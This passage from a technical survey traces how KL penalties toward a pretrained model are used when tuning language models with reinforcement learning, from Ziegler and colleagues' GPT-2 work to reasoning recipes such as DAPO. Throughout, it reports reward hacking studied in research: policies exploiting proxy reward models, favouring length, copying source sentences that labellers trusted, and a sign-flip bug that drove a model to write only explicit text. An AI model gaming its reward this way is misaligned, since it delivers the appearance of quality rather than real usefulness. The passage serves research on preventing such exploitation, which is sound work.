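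The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. On this formula, a policy loses its whole gain once its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or 7.4, times the value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later.

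Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy score at a given KL distance rose, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, which they compared to stopping training early. It can therefore prevent over-optimisation by making the policy settle before the gold score peaks. They warned that the lack of improvement might depend on their settings.

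"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL divergence to measure how hard a reward has been optimised. Choosing the best of 1,000 sampled answers moves the output distribution only 5.9 nats from the starting model, while reinforcement learning uses far more KL for a similar gain. A small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour at low KL. KL can also grow large without changing either the proxy reward used in training or the true reward it approximates.

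*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for one known exploit, longer answers, did not stop quality from falling and may have made the fall worse. Handwritten fixes like the penalty on carbon chains could fail in the same way, since removing one exploit can leave others in place.

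The safe distance also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a scaling law that includes the number of human comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

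In the one-in-a-million example, the exploit came to make up nearly all of the output. An exploit can also do damage while remaining rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true usefulness plus an error, and examines the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the prior produces outputs with a reward error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could raise the share of outputs with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. This would add at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the prior of 0.08 nats. Raising the share with errors above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 instead would also add at least about 10, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward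 with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all of its output stays the same and is no more useful.

With light-tailed errors this can't happen, because a policy close to the prior can gain only a limited reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit.

Tests of two open reward models found mostly light-tailed rewards. The best string found in a search for extreme rewards had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model, so writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so it doesn't rule out an exploit that requires less divergence.

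Over-optimisation shouldn't occur when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of how useful the answer is, yet the gold scores of Gao and colleagues fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because real errors aren't independent of usefulness. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep rewarding length after the answers have become worse. They concluded that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why tuning on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

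Kwa and colleagues recommend a light-tailed or bounded reward, though a bound can cause other errors. For instance, a trading program with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both exceeded the limit.

The prior itself can also be untrustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that a KL constraint toward a prior that predicts a trusted person's actions can fail to control a sufficiently advanced system, even if the person's actual behaviour would have been a safe standard. The predictor has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take, so the KL penalty for those actions is finite. They consider current systems too weak to show this exact failure, but found signs of it when they tuned a language model. The replacement they propose is so far theoretical.

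### Other ways to limit the change

A large increase in the probability of a rare output adds little to the KL divergence but far more to the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_x q(x)^2/p(x) - 1$. If a one-in-a-million string rises to 1% of the output, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments, including tuning a language model on human preferences. Chi-squared did about as well as KL or better in all five. In the other four environments, penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each state also worked better than penalising changes in its choice of action within a state, because slight changes in each action can lead to very different states after many steps.

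Newer results are less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested such penalties on state visits in four small gridworlds, with three policies in each: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the truly better policy first. In two of the gridworlds, no KL penalty weight did this in any of ten runs, whichever of two learning methods produced the policies. A penalty based on the square root of chi-squared succeeded in 30% of runs in one of these two gridworlds under one method, and never in the other gridworld.

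There may be no suitable penalty weight, because improvement, like exploitation, requires moving away from the prior. Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 1 at a distance of 0 from the prior, the better policy earns 3 at a distance of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 8 at a distance of 4. The better policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 1, and beats the exploiting one only if it is above 2.5, so no weight favors it over both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma. Unless the prior or the reward is already good, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one allows exploitation.

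Whether a network exploits its rewards may also depend on the path training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the prior, much as in the original Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues. In theory, $k$ rounds of this have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the experiment, the two methods reached similar scores on the reward model, but the version with resets had a significantly higher true reward. Since the two methods share an optimum, the paper attributes the difference to the course of training.

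Gradient regularization aims for flat optima, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cautions that the theory linking flat optima to accurate rewards assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy. A network that generates letters or words meets neither condition.

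## Which parts of the method did later language-model training keep?

Later work on language models kept the KL penalty toward a frozen pretrained model but replaced most of the rest of the method. A few months after the first Way Off-Policy paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 on human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They wrote that they followed Jaques and colleagues in using a KL constraint to stop the tuned model from drifting too far from the pretrained one. Since 2025, some recipes for training language models to reason have dropped the penalty as well.

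### What Ziegler and colleagues cited, and why they used the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues credit the earlier music and dialogue papers only for the penalty, though they also mention the 2017 melody paper as an example of rewards that a program can compute and the 2019 dialogue paper as an earlier use of human reactions. They credit other work for their method of collecting human judgements. They give the optimal policy, the prior multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, without a citation. The same formula follows from the RL Tuner draft and from older control theory, so the match doesn't show where they got it.

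They gave three reasons for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus.
- It keeps the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid.
- It keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the people judging style were not asked to check.

The third reason is similar to Jaques and colleagues' first motive, which was to keep what the network had learned from data. The second is a more specific version of their worry that the model would exploit the reward. A music rule scores a fifth repeated note the same way wherever it occurs, but a learned reward is an estimate fitted to examples. If those examples came from the original model, the estimate becomes less reliable as the tuned model moves away from it.

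Ziegler and colleagues also printed samples from models tuned without the KL penalty, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward. The output was gibberish, with runs such as "easily easily easily". An entropy bonus alone, which is one half of the KL penalty, also gave gibberish. They printed only a handful of samples, but the result complements the sulphur experiment of Olivecrona and colleagues, where the other half, the log-prior reward, also did badly without the entropy term and gave small, simple molecules.

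A bug separated the two motives more sharply by flipping the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the resulting model was optimized for negative sentiment but still stayed close to natural language. Because labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that, whatever the opening.

### The two designs compared

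| Part | Chatbots of Jaques and colleagues | GPT-2 models of Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Hierarchical recurrent network, 76.6 million weights in 2020 | Transformer, 774 million weights |
| Learning algorithm | Q-learning and Ψ-learning | Policy gradient (PPO) |
| Reward | Hand-designed measures of the chat, many based on users' replies | Model trained on people's choices between four texts |
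| Text used for tuning | Recorded chats with other bots | Fresh samples from the model being tuned |
| Penalty weight | Fixed, $c = 2$ | Fixed for summaries, adjusted during training for style |
| Discount | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much one update can change the probabilities of the sampled text. It needs no Q-values, so the penalty can go straight into the reward for a text $y$ written in response to $x$:

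$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the pretrained model. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the KL-control objective, so $\beta$ plays the same role as the temperature $c$.

This reward depends on the policy itself, which could complicate the gradient. Korbak and colleagues showed why it doesn't. Differentiating the average reward gives

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla R] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[R\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

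The first term is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi] = -\beta\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the term is zero, and an ordinary policy-gradient update handles the penalty correctly.

Using fresh samples also removes the problem that Way Off-Policy was built to solve, because the reward model scores any strange phrase that the tuned model starts to produce more often. The reward model can still be wrong about text unlike its training examples, so Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting new human labels during tuning. This made little difference for style, but people preferred the summaries from the model tuned with new labels about 65% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues warned that differences between training runs could explain much of that gap.

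The learned reward needed surprisingly few labels, with about 5,000 human choices for the style tasks and up to 60,000 for summarization. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. The researchers asked labellers to choose among four texts instead, which does not require a shared scale.

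The change of architecture seems the least important difference. Jaques and colleagues described their method as independent of architecture, and chose recurrent networks because those had worked better than transformers on their dialogue data.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty weight $\beta$ during training because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the pretrained model. They chose a target distance and raised $\beta$ slightly whenever the policy was beyond it, or lowered it when the policy was too close. Each adjustment could change $\beta$ by at most 2%. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in total over 24 tokens. A fixed temperature keeps the penalty per nat of divergence from the prior constant, whereas this controller varies the penalty to keep the policy near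 the target distance.

### What the penalty preserved in GPT-2

People preferred the tuned GPT-2's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. The KL-controlled chatbots had done worse than their untuned networks, but comparing the two results is unfair to the chatbots because the GPT-2 labellers picked the happiest or most vivid text, which is what the reward measured, while the chatbot users rated whole conversations.

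A weak penalty can preserve little of the original model's behavior, as happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize. They scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 under the original model, then used $\beta = 0.1$ for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Even at 0.1, scoring one standard deviation higher multiplies a summary's odds under the ideal policy by about 22,000. The tuned models mostly stopped writing their own sentences and instead copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

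Copying made the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found no unsupported statements in 29 of 30 news summaries from the tuned model, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model. But labellers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, by 84% to 16% for news, and the researchers suspected that labellers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy. When the researchers trained the model on human summaries before applying the same tuning, whole-sentence copying fell to 30% for news and 6% for Reddit. The starting model mattered a great deal, as it did for the melody networks of Mira et al.

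### Learning from recorded conversations after 2020

Offline value learning continued on a smaller scale. In 2022, Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns values from recorded text, keeps the estimates conservative, and implicitly limits them to what the text supports. These values then steer a language model as it generates. G-learning also keeps a language model alongside its learned values, but this similarity doesn't show that ILQL was derived from it.

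Snell and colleagues reported that ILQL could optimise a reward more effectively than earlier approaches to end-to-end dialogue. That summary doesn't single out Ψ-learning or Way Off-Policy, or address how much of the original language model each method preserves.

*Q-SFT* (2024) treats Q-learning as a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the network needs no new output layer for values. This reduces the mismatch between Q-values and a language model's outputs, which had led Li and colleagues to avoid Q-learning in 2016.

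Other work avoids Q-values entirely. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains on recorded conversations in the ordinary way but gives more weight to those with higher rewards. If two replies to the same message are equally common in the data and have rewards of 1 and 3, the ideal model writes them 25% and 75% of the time. This calculation uses no values for unrecorded replies, so there is no obvious way for the error that ruined Batch Q to arise. The paper reports higher rewards and better language than competing methods on question answering over several turns. However, its conversations were simulated by a language model, and the paper acknowledges that the quality of the recordings is critical.

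*Grounded in Reality* (2025) trains a model on conversations led by experts. At each turn, the model writes a question and decides whether to continue or stop. The method infers the reward from what the expert did, so it doesn't treat a user's thanks as proof of a good answer. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training over several turns, cites the 2020 chatbot paper, but the citation alone doesn't show that it adopted any part of that paper's method.

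### Reasoning models without a penalty

Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Developers often train them on problems with checkable answers, so a program can supply the reward. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for such training, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, and removes the KL penalty.

The recipe's stated reason for dropping the restriction is that a reasoning model's distribution "can diverge significantly from the initial model", which makes the restriction unnecessary. This explains why a designer might want the model to move away from its starting point, but it doesn't show that the model loses nothing of value by doing so. The recipe handles exploitation separately, by using the answer check instead of a learned reward model.

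The KL penalty barely limits a model that is learning to do reliably what it can already do sometimes, but it can block a skill that the starting model almost entirely lacks. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the penalty weight is 0.1, and the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time, then the ideal policy solves it 99.98% of the time, and correct answers keep their relative odds. If the starting model solves the problem once in a million attempts, the ideal policy succeeds only about 2% of the time.

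DAPO still limits individual updates. It compares each token's probability with its probability under the recent policy that generated the sample, and stops rewarding an increase beyond 28%. Nine successive 28% increases could still raise a token's probability from 0.10 to about 0.92. Like the original Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues, DAPO restrains each step without tying the final policy to the pretrained model.

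*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO by default. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing it encourages exploration but may let the policy drift into incoherent or irrelevant text, a problem Ziegler and colleagues had seen in their samples.

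The penalty is still in use, however. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as "commonly added" when training with checkable rewards, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in the objective it analyses. For training on human preferences, the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit errors in the reward model, which was Jaques and colleagues' second motive, but does not give their first.

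Some researchers have changed what the penalty protects. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that periodically replacing the prior with the current policy helped. It also tested keeping the original prior and weakening the penalty in stages, which worked better than a fixed penalty but not better than replacing the prior. The paper's explanation is that each new prior keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round. Such a penalty preserves the results of recent tuning but gives no special protection to what the model learned from its original data.

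### Does reinforcement learning forget less anyway?

Dropping the KL penalty would do little harm if reinforcement learning stayed close to the pretrained model without it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays closer to the pretrained model than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers. They tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Their reinforcement learning used only a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

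Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on unrelated tests, while supervised tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised tuning can pull it toward answers it would rarely write.

One test of this used a small network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. It can become perfectly accurate on this image by raising the two even answers in proportion, to 0.83 and 0.17, for a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the original network. If the training label is always "8", the network becomes equally accurate, but the divergence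 is 2.30 nats.

In this toy task, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate set of clothing images. Supervised training on the closest set of correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the algorithm mattered mainly through the distribution it led to. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% as if it held across the different kinds of training, without noting that it came from the toy task.

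A competing explanation is that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without these negative examples. Both methods that trained on the model's own output stayed closer to the original model, even though one of them used no negative examples. This result favours their account.

These results support the idea behind the first motive, that staying close to the pretrained model preserves what it knows, but they make an explicit penalty look less necessary. They don't show that the penalty is useless, because the main comparison didn't include reinforcement learning with one. Shenfeld and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the penalty reduces forgetting. Their forgetting law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the tuned model, while KL control uses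 the reverse direction. The divergence in their law rises steeply when outputs that were common under the original model become very unlikely under the tuned model, whereas the usual penalty rises only slightly.

The finding also does not carry over easily to the chatbots. Training on a model's own output naturally limits how far it moves from the prior. The chatbots' Q-learning lacked this limit because it trained on sentences that other bots had written, and without the KL penalty it drifted away from the prior.
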